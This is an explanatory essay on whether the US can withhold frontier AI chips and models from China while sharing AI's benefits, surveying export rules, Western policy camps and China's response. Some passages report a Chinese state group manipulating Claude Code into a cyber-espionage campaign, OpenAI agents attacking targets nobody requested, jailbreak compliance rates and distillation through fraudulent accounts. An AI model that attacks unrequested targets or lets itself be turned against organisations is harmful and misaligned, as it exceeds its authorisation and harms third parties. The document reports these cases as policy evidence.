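# Withholding frontier AI while sharing its benefits: can the line be drawn, and would rivals accept it?

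## What can be withheld, what can be offered, and who is offered what today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training one takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, so only a small number of companies build them. Most of these companies are in the United States, and most of the rest are in China. The models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the same skills, known as weapons-relevant capabilities, would materially help a user to attack computer networks, build biological or chemical weapons, or fight a war.

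A country whose firms lead in frontier AI (the leader, currently the United States) has a motive to keep part of the technology from the country competing for its place (the rival, currently China). It also has motives to share. Sales bring revenue, and access brings influence in third countries, which want AI but neither lead nor compete for the lead. A rival with a secure share of the gains might also feel less need to race. Together, these motives lead to a policy of withholding the most dangerous compute and models while offering AI services, medicines and productivity gains. The dividing line is the boundary between what is withheld and what is offered, and it is far from settled whether anyone can draw it.

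Suppose the leader refuses its rival the best chips and models, but offers the rival's schools an AI tutor, its programmers a coding assistant and its hospitals a cancer drug that AI helped to find. The leader's officials would say they were withholding weapons. The rival's officials could reply that they would also have used those chips to train their own tutors and find their own drugs, so the leader is holding back their progress. Both descriptions are accurate, because the same chips have military and civilian uses. How much weight each deserves depends on the form in which AI is shared.

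### Four layers

Chips are the most versatile thing a leader in AI can share. The same compute can train a new model, adjust an existing one or run an application (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). A recipient that owns chips decides how to use them, and the seller has no practical way to get them back, though it can stop selling more.

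Rented computing time can serve the same purpose as purchased chips, but the hardware stays in the provider's data centre, and Dennis and colleagues note that the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. The tenant keeps whatever it has trained, though, so a large enough lease transfers nearly as much ability as a purchase. Chinese firms seem to have made use of this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in the mid-2020s they could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers.

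Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, copy it, alter it and train away its refusals, provided they have chips to run it on. No one can recall the copies. When a developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, everyone can get them. Recipients get all of the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, but not the compute or know-how to train its successor.

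The tutor and the coding assistant are examples of served access. The model stays on its owner's computers or a cloud company's, and the user sends requests and receives answers. The owner can monitor and filter the traffic, serve an older or narrower model than its best, limit the speed, or cut the user off. The user still keeps the finished code, the lessons learned, and the answers. A rival can train its own model on those answers. This technique, called distillation, passes on part of the stronger model's ability.

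The cancer drug, cheaper goods and payments out of AI profits are all finished benefits. A patient who takes the drug learns nothing about building AI. The leader cannot take back a delivered dose, though it can stop the next shipment. Money, however, can help a government build AI if anyone will sell it chips.

| Layer | What the recipient can do with it | Can the leader take it back? | Ability it transfers |
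|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing time | Train, alter and run any model the quantity allows | Owned chips: no. Rented time: yes, but not the models already trained on it | The means to build and run AI independently |
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter that model, given chips | No | Everything that model can do |
| Served access | Get answers and work done, within the owner's filters | Yes, at once, but not the answers already given | Use of the model while service lasts, and part of its ability through distillation |
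| Finished benefits | Consume, use or spend them | Not what has arrived; only future supply | None in AI directly, though money can buy the other layers |

Forms of sharing nearer the top of the table generally transfer more ability. Revocability does not follow that order and is highest for rented time and served access, the only two forms a recipient could lose overnight.

### Benefits and power

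Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sort benefit sharing by stage of production. A state or company can share the resources that go into AI: compute, data, skilled people and information about training methods. It can also share access to finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces or open-source models, or share the financial proceeds, for instance a portion of company profits or tax revenue. Clare, Manning and Dennis describe the trade-offs in their summary of the report. Sharing resources lets more countries develop their own AI, which raises the worry that dual-use technology will spread. Sharing access is comparatively tractable but needs rules against misuse. Sharing money gives recipients the most freedom, but it is hard to organise and may do nothing for a country that wants to help develop the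 technology.

This scheme needs adjusting to help answer whether a line can be drawn. It puts both a monitored service and published weights in the access category, although a leader can end the service tomorrow and can never recall the weights. Its last category covers money, so the drug doesn't clearly fit anywhere. The four layers separate what the leader can take back from what it can't, and count medicines along with cash.

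The GovAI paper also lists five difficulties with sharing. It may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries when the paper was written. It may be intractable, because companies resist giving up profits and states resist giving up strategic assets. It may increase risk by spreading dangerous capabilities or by intensifying a competition in which developers neglect safety. The strategic aims of leading states may constrain it, as American chip controls already do. And a powerful state may use it to press a dependent recipient into policies against the recipient's own interest. Dennis and colleagues observe that such coercion is a drawback for anyone who wants self-determination for poorer countries but may appeal to a state with geopolitical aims. With served access, for example, the leader can cut the recipient off, which reassures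 the leader but gives the recipient reason to fear coercion.

Most of the literature is about sharing with poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues are more tentative about sharing with rivals. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might consider restricted and conditional sharing with competitor states, to reassure them that their fundamental economic and security interests would survive. They add that this would pose greater political and security problems than other kinds of sharing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes withholding part of benefit-sharing itself, which it defines as redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The last two conflict when the technology transferred is a large cluster of chips, though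 not when it is a crop-disease application.

That collision stems from the difference between sharing benefits and sharing power. Benefit sharing, such as giving out doses of a drug, makes the recipient better off but leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient about where it was. Power sharing, such as handing over the weights of the leader's best model, shifts that balance.

In between, the layers are only a rough guide, because the scale and permanence of an offer matter as well as its kind. A small allowance of rented chips for university researchers might change nothing between two states. An irrevocable claim on a large share of AI profits could change a good deal, even though it transfers no technology. Letting the rival vote on when the leader may deploy its next model would transfer a great deal of power without any chips, weights or money. The difference between sharing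 benefits and sharing power also affects what a leader can ask in return. Benefits may be enough to win cooperation on safety standards, but a rival that has to give up its own frontier programme could reasonably hold out for some power over the leader's programme.

### American offers and refusals in late 2026

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration made third countries a two-part offer on a world scale through its "AI diffusion rule". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, explain how it sorted countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained under an existing ban on advanced chips. Every other country could import the equivalent of 50,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) between 2025 and 2027, or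 twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. Trusted cloud companies could exceed these caps under security conditions, but no one could build the very largest data centres in most of these countries.

The rule also restricted model weights. Companies could export the weights of models trained on the very largest clusters only to organisations headquartered in the close allies, under strict cybersecurity standards. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy read the rule's purpose as keeping the most powerful systems at home and in allied countries while leaving the great majority of commerce unrestricted. They describe the result as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage over undecided states. Several partners left out of the favoured group, including India and Israel, complained.

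The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Export promotion replaced much of it. In March 2026, the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that America's lead in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". The programme invites groups of companies to assemble complete packages with five parts: hardware, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as healthcare, education and agriculture (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). American officials then present the approved packages to "allies and partners".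 The packages receive priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing, but neither licences nor financing are guaranteed.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department approved the first 33 consortia, as IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese technology news report, recounts; Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 companies leading them, Microsoft and IBM included. (By then the programme had swapped "AI" for "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.)

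All this is government-assisted selling, which is quite different from benefit sharing in the GovAI sense. It also has the redundancy problem. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration must use the programme as economic statecraft, not merely approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

The United States makes other offers through separate channels. The State Department started a programme in August 2026 to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the department also began that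 month to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the danger that chips would end up elsewhere. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

The export programme excludes China. No consortium may include a member, subcontractor or local partner from a "country of concern", which the law firm memo Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) summarises as the exclusion of Chinese companies and technologies. The programme also favours proposals for markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern.

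Washington lets China buy an older AI chip, Nvidia's second-tier H200, under licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy this way. A January 2026 rule lets officials judge licence applications case by case where they would otherwise presume denial. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to House committee figures in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having links to the Chinese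 military. However, Nvidia describes its shipments as limited and says it has now stopped them, and Bessent says China has placed few orders.

A cautious leader might be expected to offer served access first, but American companies refuse some customers themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places where it does not sell, including China, wherever those companies operate. Rented computing time is being restricted too, since the November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered firms with large amounts of compute. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said in the same statement that the United States is committed to promoting the global adoption of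 American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Chinese users, like everyone else, can still download any open-weight model that an American developer publishes.

American practice towards China therefore comes close to reversing the two-part offer. Washington has been willing to license chips, which their owner can use independently and no one can recall, while at least one leading company withholds a monitored service that it could filter and switch off. None of these measures sets aside AI-derived medicines or a share of AI profits for China. According to Bessent, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they did agree that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He added that this AI agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

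## Three Western policies: share the products, sell widely, or withhold widely

Washington licenses some AI exports to China and refuses others, without following a single theory of what those exports do. Western writers have argued for three more consistent policies. Some want the leader to share AI's products but keep the means of making them. Others want it to sell nearly everything to nearly everyone, arguing that America gains influence when countries depend on its AI. A third group wants it to refuse China almost everything, arguing that a service that makes a rival richer, or its engineers faster, also makes that rival stronger.

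In late 2024, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officials, executives and academics about exports to third countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and found a comparable split. One camp wanted to control exports, one to spread them, and one to use them as leverage for concessions. On sales to China, the camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Advocates of wide sale would often exclude the Chinese government, and advocates of refusing China tend to want as many sales as possible everywhere else. They still disagree about which Chinese users should be allowed which services, and for how long.

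### Keep the means, share the products

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, summed up the case for narrow restriction as "small yard, high fence". Under this approach, a government strictly controls a short list of technologies with serious military uses and continues to trade in everything else. Other countries, including China, then have less reason to treat the controls as an attack on their whole economy. The slogan leaves open how long the list should be, which is hard to decide for AI because the same chips have both military and civilian uses. Biden's own diffusion rule, which capped chip exports to most of the world, is hard to describe as narrow.

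In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist Michael McFaul defends a similar middle course, which he calls a "Goldilocks solution". The United States would keep trading with China and investing there but limit Chinese access to technology that threatens American security. He estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade, and he doubts that developing countries would follow Washington into a divided world economy. He also argues that trade helps security, because a China that depends on foreign markets has more to lose by invading Taiwan. On that reasoning, refusing to sell China even ordinary AI products would remove a restraint on it.

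Under Sullivan's formula, other countries may buy what lies outside the yard. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, would oblige the leading states to share it. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology. States that joined would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, so that any frontier system in their territory met common safety standards against global catastrophe.
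- They would share the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
- They would coordinate export controls and other measures, so that non-members could not develop or acquire high-risk systems.

Each commitment supports the others. Sharing compensates members for accepting regulation and doing without some technology, while export controls stop outsiders from undercutting the members. The United States and its allies could back all the commitments by threatening to expel any state that broke the rules and cut it off from frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks this threat is credible because these countries contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

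O'Keefe would draw the line by testing models. A model with no capability that contributes meaningfully to large-scale risks falls outside the agreement, and each member can do what it likes with it. For a model that has such a capability, members need clear rules on whether and how anyone may deploy it. The threshold stays at a set level of capability however far the frontier moves.

O'Keefe mainly worries that a state might collect the benefits of sharing and then leave the agreement with the chips and weights. Benefit sharing, he writes, has to empower the recipients and also survive their defection. He lists subsidised access to deployed models, help with adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, domestic capacity-building, and cash. Subsidised access easily survives defection, and dedicated capacity does if the machines are outside the recipient's territory.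 Nobody can take back the skills gained through capacity-building. The safest benefits are therefore the ones that leave the recipient most dependent. O'Keefe also wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, but he offers no design that both gives them that control and protects against defection.

He acknowledges other gaps. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the material the nuclear analogy relies on. Nobody knows whether states can monitor compliance at a tolerable cost, and governments may enforce the rules less strictly against their own national champions. He also leaves open whether membership should extend beyond democracies, so Chips for Peace is currently mainly an offer to third countries, and the rival may or may not be admitted.

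The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, proposes a similar division on grounds of American advantage. Its *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends keeping the most capable computing infrastructure in the United States and its closest allies and supplying other partners with "subfrontier" compute. It also calls for supporting valuable downstream applications, the finished tools that people build on AI models, to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute.

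A national frontier programme takes a great deal of money and electricity, and a government has less to gain from one if American tools already help its farmers and hospitals. But governments also want independence, and CNAS itself reports that even close allies are calling for non-American compute because they distrust Washington's growing use of economic tools for security purposes. Better applications don't address that distrust. CNAS suggests technical privacy safeguards in response to concerns about sovereignty. These would protect a partner's data but would not stop Washington from cutting off the supply.

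CNAS also defines its line differently from O'Keefe. "Subfrontier" is relative to the best systems at the time, so the line moves up as they improve. This is close to a lag rule, which withholds everything newer than a set age. By CNAS's figures, the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves every eight months, so after two years a partner with the same chips could train a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start. The chip allowances can also be large. The American agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which CNAS welcomes as long as it comes with security measures, envisages 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, far more than the diffusion rule would have allowed most countries in three years.

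### Amodei's offer, from 2024 to 2026

Unlike CNAS and O'Keefe, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, designed an offer mainly for the rival in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment, and gain military superiority. At the same time, the coalition would offer the benefits of powerful AI to a growing number of countries that supported its aims. Its adversaries would eventually be isolated and better off taking the same bargain, giving up the competition in return for the benefits.

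The bargain depends on a lead so large that the adversary sees no point in continuing to compete. The adversary must also trust that the benefits will keep coming after it stops, when it has the least power to insist on them.

By mid-2026 the offer looked more like club membership. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the coalition's members should share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also share AI's economic benefits among themselves, for instance by aligning their rules for approving medicines so that new drugs reached patients sooner. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit less aligned countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Amodei hoped the entire world would eventually join.

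One of those standards is the rejection of AI-powered repression, so joining would require the Chinese government to change how it governs at home as well as end a technological contest abroad. This condition is much more demanding, or at least more explicit, than the adversary's side of the bargain in the 2024 essay. Amodei also planned for refusal. He argued that even a partial coalition would put democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remained committed to repression.

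In September 2026, Amodei shifted the subject of the negotiation to the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted every frontier company to host outside evaluators, companies in democracies to coordinate limits, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

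Amodei proposed both withholding technology from China and cooperating with it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and reports his view that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, reports that he proposed four ascending levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

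This still offers China American restraint in return for its own, and Amodei devotes a sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. But none of these accounts mentions giving China medicines, access to models or a share of revenue, which were the point of the 2024 bargain. The chip controls don't appear to be up for negotiation either.

The New Indian Express columnist objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. By Amodei's reasoning the two aims fit together, because the lead gives American companies time to slow down. If they are ten months ahead, they can devote at most ten months to safety work before Chinese companies pass them. The plan's weakness is that it offers China little, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. If American restraint lasts only while China stays behind, the added safety is nearly all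 Beijing gains by slowing down.

### Sell widely and gain from reliance

Mark Jamison, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026) that American operating systems, cloud services and software became world standards because businesses and consumers everywhere wanted to use them. Their popularity brought profits and influence, and drew foreign talent to the United States. Jamison wrote in July 2026, after reports that Beijing was considering tighter limits on exports of its best models. He thinks such limits would be a mistake that Washington could benefit from.

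He thinks selling widely strengthens the seller in two ways. More users give developers more data and feedback to improve a model, and more programmers write software that works with it. Countries that build their economies around American technology also become more likely to adopt American standards and buy American products. Refusing customers has the opposite effect, because they buy from a competitor instead. There is some support for this in Saudi Arabia's response to American restrictions on its purchases of advanced chips. Carnegie's researchers report that Saudi Arabia then increased its joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They don't claim that the restrictions alone caused this.

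The Trump administration's case for exporting whole packages of American AI rests on much the same premise. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said in April 2025 that the United States had "a duty to promote American technological leadership" as well as protect it. Selling the whole package matters to this argument because a foreign data centre full of American chips can still run Chinese models. A country that also runs its hospitals on American models and applications would find it much harder to switch. Carnegie's researchers found that advocates of wide export care about speed for the same reason, since the first supplier of cloud computing or AI applications may keep the market.

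Jamison does, however, accept refusing sales where an AI capability has clear military applications and where adversary governments are involved. He objects to restrictions that catch ordinary foreign customers, and warns against confusing denial to strategic rivals with "the throttling of access for everyone else". He doesn't say whether Chinese private companies count as legitimate customers or as part of the rival. Even selling widely needs a dividing line, because someone has to decide which capabilities are clearly military and which customers are acting for a government.

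He is also sceptical of chip controls. In June 2026, he writes, a Chinese developer released a model that might match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. If so, the controls failed to stop China from reaching a dangerous capability, and Washington gained little for what it gave up. But he treats both the model's equal performance and the origin of the chips as tentative. One successful training run is also weak evidence of how many chips China can make. A country might train a strong model on domestic hardware and still lack the compute to serve it to millions of users or run the experiments needed to develop the next one.

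The case for reliance is much stronger for third countries than for China. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that China's "dual circulation" strategy aims to free China from foreign inputs while making other countries depend on Chinese products. If he is right, Beijing will buy American technology only until it can replace it. China's weak demand for licensed H200s is consistent with that strategy. But an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese firms may want the chips more than their government does.

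Amodei's more basic objection is that people who want to spread American technology around the world have learned the wrong lesson from the internet and telecommunications. He expects AI to soon be the dominant source of military and economic power, so market share would do little to make up for a rival's faster progress. Carnegie's researchers traced the same disagreement to different forecasts. Advocates of control often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a short delay valuable. Advocates of wide export sometimes expect AI to spread gradually over decades, which would make customers and standards matter more.

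### Withhold widely

The case for refusing China nearly everything depends on showing why even a harmless service should count as a threat. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told senators that the Chinese Communist Party seeks dominance and control of critical technologies rather than coexistence or comparative advantage. On this view, a sale that fills a gap in China's AI industry helps a future competitor survive long enough to displace the seller. He says this happened in 5G telecommunications, where Western technology filled Chinese companies' gaps until they could compete globally, backed by subsidies and coercion. He regards advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the AI gap.

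Beyond chips, he asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting access to frontier models for companies headquartered in China, including access from abroad. Chinese law can compel these companies to share data and cooperate with the military and intelligence services, so in his view the government can turn a civilian customer into a state user on demand. American models also make Chinese platforms more attractive to third countries, where the two powers compete. He expressed regret that well-intentioned Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers lose access to the best AI, and he blamed the Party's policies for this.

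He also described a case of misuse from September 2025, when Anthropic detected and disrupted what it assessed, with high confidence, to be a cyber espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at the main decision points. The episode is good evidence that an ordinary coding service can be used as a weapon, but weaker evidence for refusing all Chinese customers, because a ban does little against attackers who hide who they are. Anthropic caught the campaign because the model ran on a service that it could monitor and shut off.

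The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gave a similar diagnosis in the title of its report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives a fuller account by comparing two futures. In one, Washington closes the routes by which Chinese laboratories obtain American compute and models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Washington leaves those routes open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

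The two routes are smuggled or remotely used chips, and distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories have the talent to keep up and lack only the compute. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much aggregate computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. These projections rest on company roadmaps and assumptions about enforcement, so the 11-fold estimate in particular describes the result if the controls succeed, not how likely they are to succeed.

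Anthropic argues for withholding AI services as well as chips from China because AI now helps to build AI and, the company says, Chinese laboratories use American models as tools in their own research. A coding assistant sold to a Chinese software company could therefore shorten the time to China's next frontier model even if nobody distilled it.

The other part concerns use across the economy. Anthropic sees competition in the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability during the economic transition. It argues that China could more than make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster in its industries and security services. Chhabra pointed out that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, with over 200 times the shipbuilding capacity. On this view, a tool that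 made factories more productive would help Chinese mobilisation more than American. If that is right, even tools that offer only innocuous productivity gains should be withheld.

Anthropic also makes a safety argument, fearing that companies and governments in a close race will skip precautions. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if America has a large lead. On this view, the lead itself would provide the bargaining power that O'Keefe would seek by sharing benefits.

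Anthropic's refusal is aimed at one country, China. The paper also urges Washington to promote American AI abroad, and in an Anthropic statement on open-weight models, Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using such models, including Chinese ones. He argued that a ban would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic has a commercial stake in these policies because it competes with Chinese developers and loses when its models are distilled, although Chhabra says that its restrictions on Chinese-owned customers sacrifice near-term profit. Wide sale also has backers with a commercial interest. Carnegie's researchers found that its support came primarily from American business.

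Critics dispute both the value of the lead and its safety. Bauschard, an education writer who agrees that the United States can't simply stop, questions what it means to "lead in AI", since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and electricity. He also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This warning matters more the larger the lead Anthropic hopes for.

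Jamison's separate objection is that restrictions encourage substitutes. Anthropic points out that China began its main programmes for chip independence years before the American controls, so the controls can't be their original cause. But the controls could still have made the programmes more urgent and given private Chinese companies a reason to buy the resulting products.

### Where the policies part

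These disagreements come down to five questions.

O'Keefe's tests assume that dangerous capabilities can often be separated from useful ones, but this may not hold for cybersecurity. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The same model can also find vulnerabilities and combine them for an attack. If fixing software and breaking into it are largely the same skill, the small yard would have to include a service that banks and hospitals want.

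Jamison would refuse adversary governments and serve legitimate customers. That works if a provider knows who its customers are and who can give them orders. Chhabra denies that the distinction holds for Chinese-owned companies, and fraudulent accounts can hide who owns a customer.

Sharing the products makes strategic sense if a country can use AI to become much richer and healthier without gaining much power relative to the leader. Anthropic's argument about adoption implies that countries often can't. McFaul would add that a richer and more connected rival has more to lose from war, so the leader might be no less safe even if the rival gains power.

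A state that gives up its own frontier programme has to trust the leader to keep supplying it, and a buyer of the full American package takes the same risk to a lesser degree. The leader may also doubt the other side. Chhabra expects Beijing to honour a technology deal only until it can make everything itself, and a leader who agrees with him has little reason to offer one.

**Does the line last?** Jamison expects restricted customers to find other suppliers, while Anthropic expects the American lead in compute to grow if Washington closes the loopholes. A fixed threshold restricts more of the frontier as models improve, whereas a lag rule eventually releases capabilities that were once too dangerous to share.

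## China's position: a line may exist, but one side cannot draw it alone

The three Western policies differ over what to withhold, but all of them leave the decision to Americans and their allies. Chinese officials and scholars object mainly to that arrangement, more than to any particular restriction. The fullest statement of their objection is *Anthropic得了美国病* (roughly, "Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published it on 30 August, less than four weeks before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington.

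Chinese officials frequently use the account to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). That puts the post somewhere between commentary and policy. No ministry signed it, so the government could drop the post's terms without retracting anything.

### Two conditions for talks

Most of the post is an attack on Anthropic. It cites a recent warning from China's industry ministry that a "backdoor" in Claude Code sent users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. It also cites developers' online complaints about unexplained background traffic, and it criticizes an automatic mode, on by default since 14 August, in which the software decides which of its own actions need approval. If the ministry is right, covertly sending out users' locations was a serious breach. The post's complaint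 about an option to skip permission checks is weaker, because users have to switch the option on themselves and its name includes the word "dangerously".

The writers also object that Anthropic, a company subject to regulation, is helping to decide which models count as dangerous. As evidence, they say it spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and gave $40 million to an organisation concerned with AI regulation. They argue that if one American firm has the power to define danger, its competitors will always end up on the unsafe side of the line.

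They then set two conditions. The first is that the two countries separate genuine security threats from technological competition. They complain that Washington calls Chinese models a threat because they are cheaper and more open, and that Anthropic disguises commercial rivalry as safety when it treats users differently by region. They want a scientific definition that both sides can accept. They say capabilities that could cause serious damage can be "jointly tested, jointly restricted", while normal research and commercial use should be free of secret interference. In their view, all participating parties must draw this line together.

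The second condition is for the United States to show that the rules bind its own companies. Before asking China to hold back models or disclose risks, Washington should investigate American developers, publish the purpose and scope of their identification mechanisms (apparently the checks that reveal who and where a user is), and accept third-party audits. Only then could the two governments have substantive talks. The writers note that Washington weakened its executive order on frontier models before issuing it. The government's access to a model before release was cut from 90 days to 30, and participation was voluntary.

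In principle, this position is close to O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. Both would test for dangerous capabilities and restrict only those. But members of Chips for Peace would settle the rules among themselves and use export controls against outsiders, while the Chinese writers want to be included before anyone writes the tests.

Both conditions are requests for power more than for benefits, since neither covers chips, access to models or a share of AI profits. A joint right to define danger would give Beijing a say in which American restrictions are legitimate. Either side could veto a line that needs both to agree, but American restrictions would stay in force during the talks, so China's veto would matter mainly for limits that Washington wanted Chinese developers to adopt.

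The post also gives a Chinese reading of Amodei's 2024 bargain, calling it a plan for the global AI order with a commanding seat reserved for Anthropic. It describes the benefits as a way to attract other countries, not as something on offer to China. It also says time is on China's side, citing a Stanford report that put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7 per cent. A small gap in overall performance can hide a larger one in a particular skill such as hacking. But a government that expects to catch up has little reason to give up its own programme in exchange for medicines developed elsewhere.

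The writers want outsiders to audit American companies first, but they don't say who would audit Chinese ones or whether third countries would help draw the line.

### Security and openness

Xi's own public remarks are milder. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to safety. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. After saying this, he could not easily deny that some uses of AI need limits.

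China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some in Washington saw it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report published in The Business Times in August 2026, mentions a 29-member cooperation group, presumably the same body, alongside China's open-weight models and its offers of technology and training to developing economies. China is therefore making its own offer to third countries. Its open models usually lag behind the best American ones, but a country that downloads the weights can keep them, and Beijing cannot switch them off.

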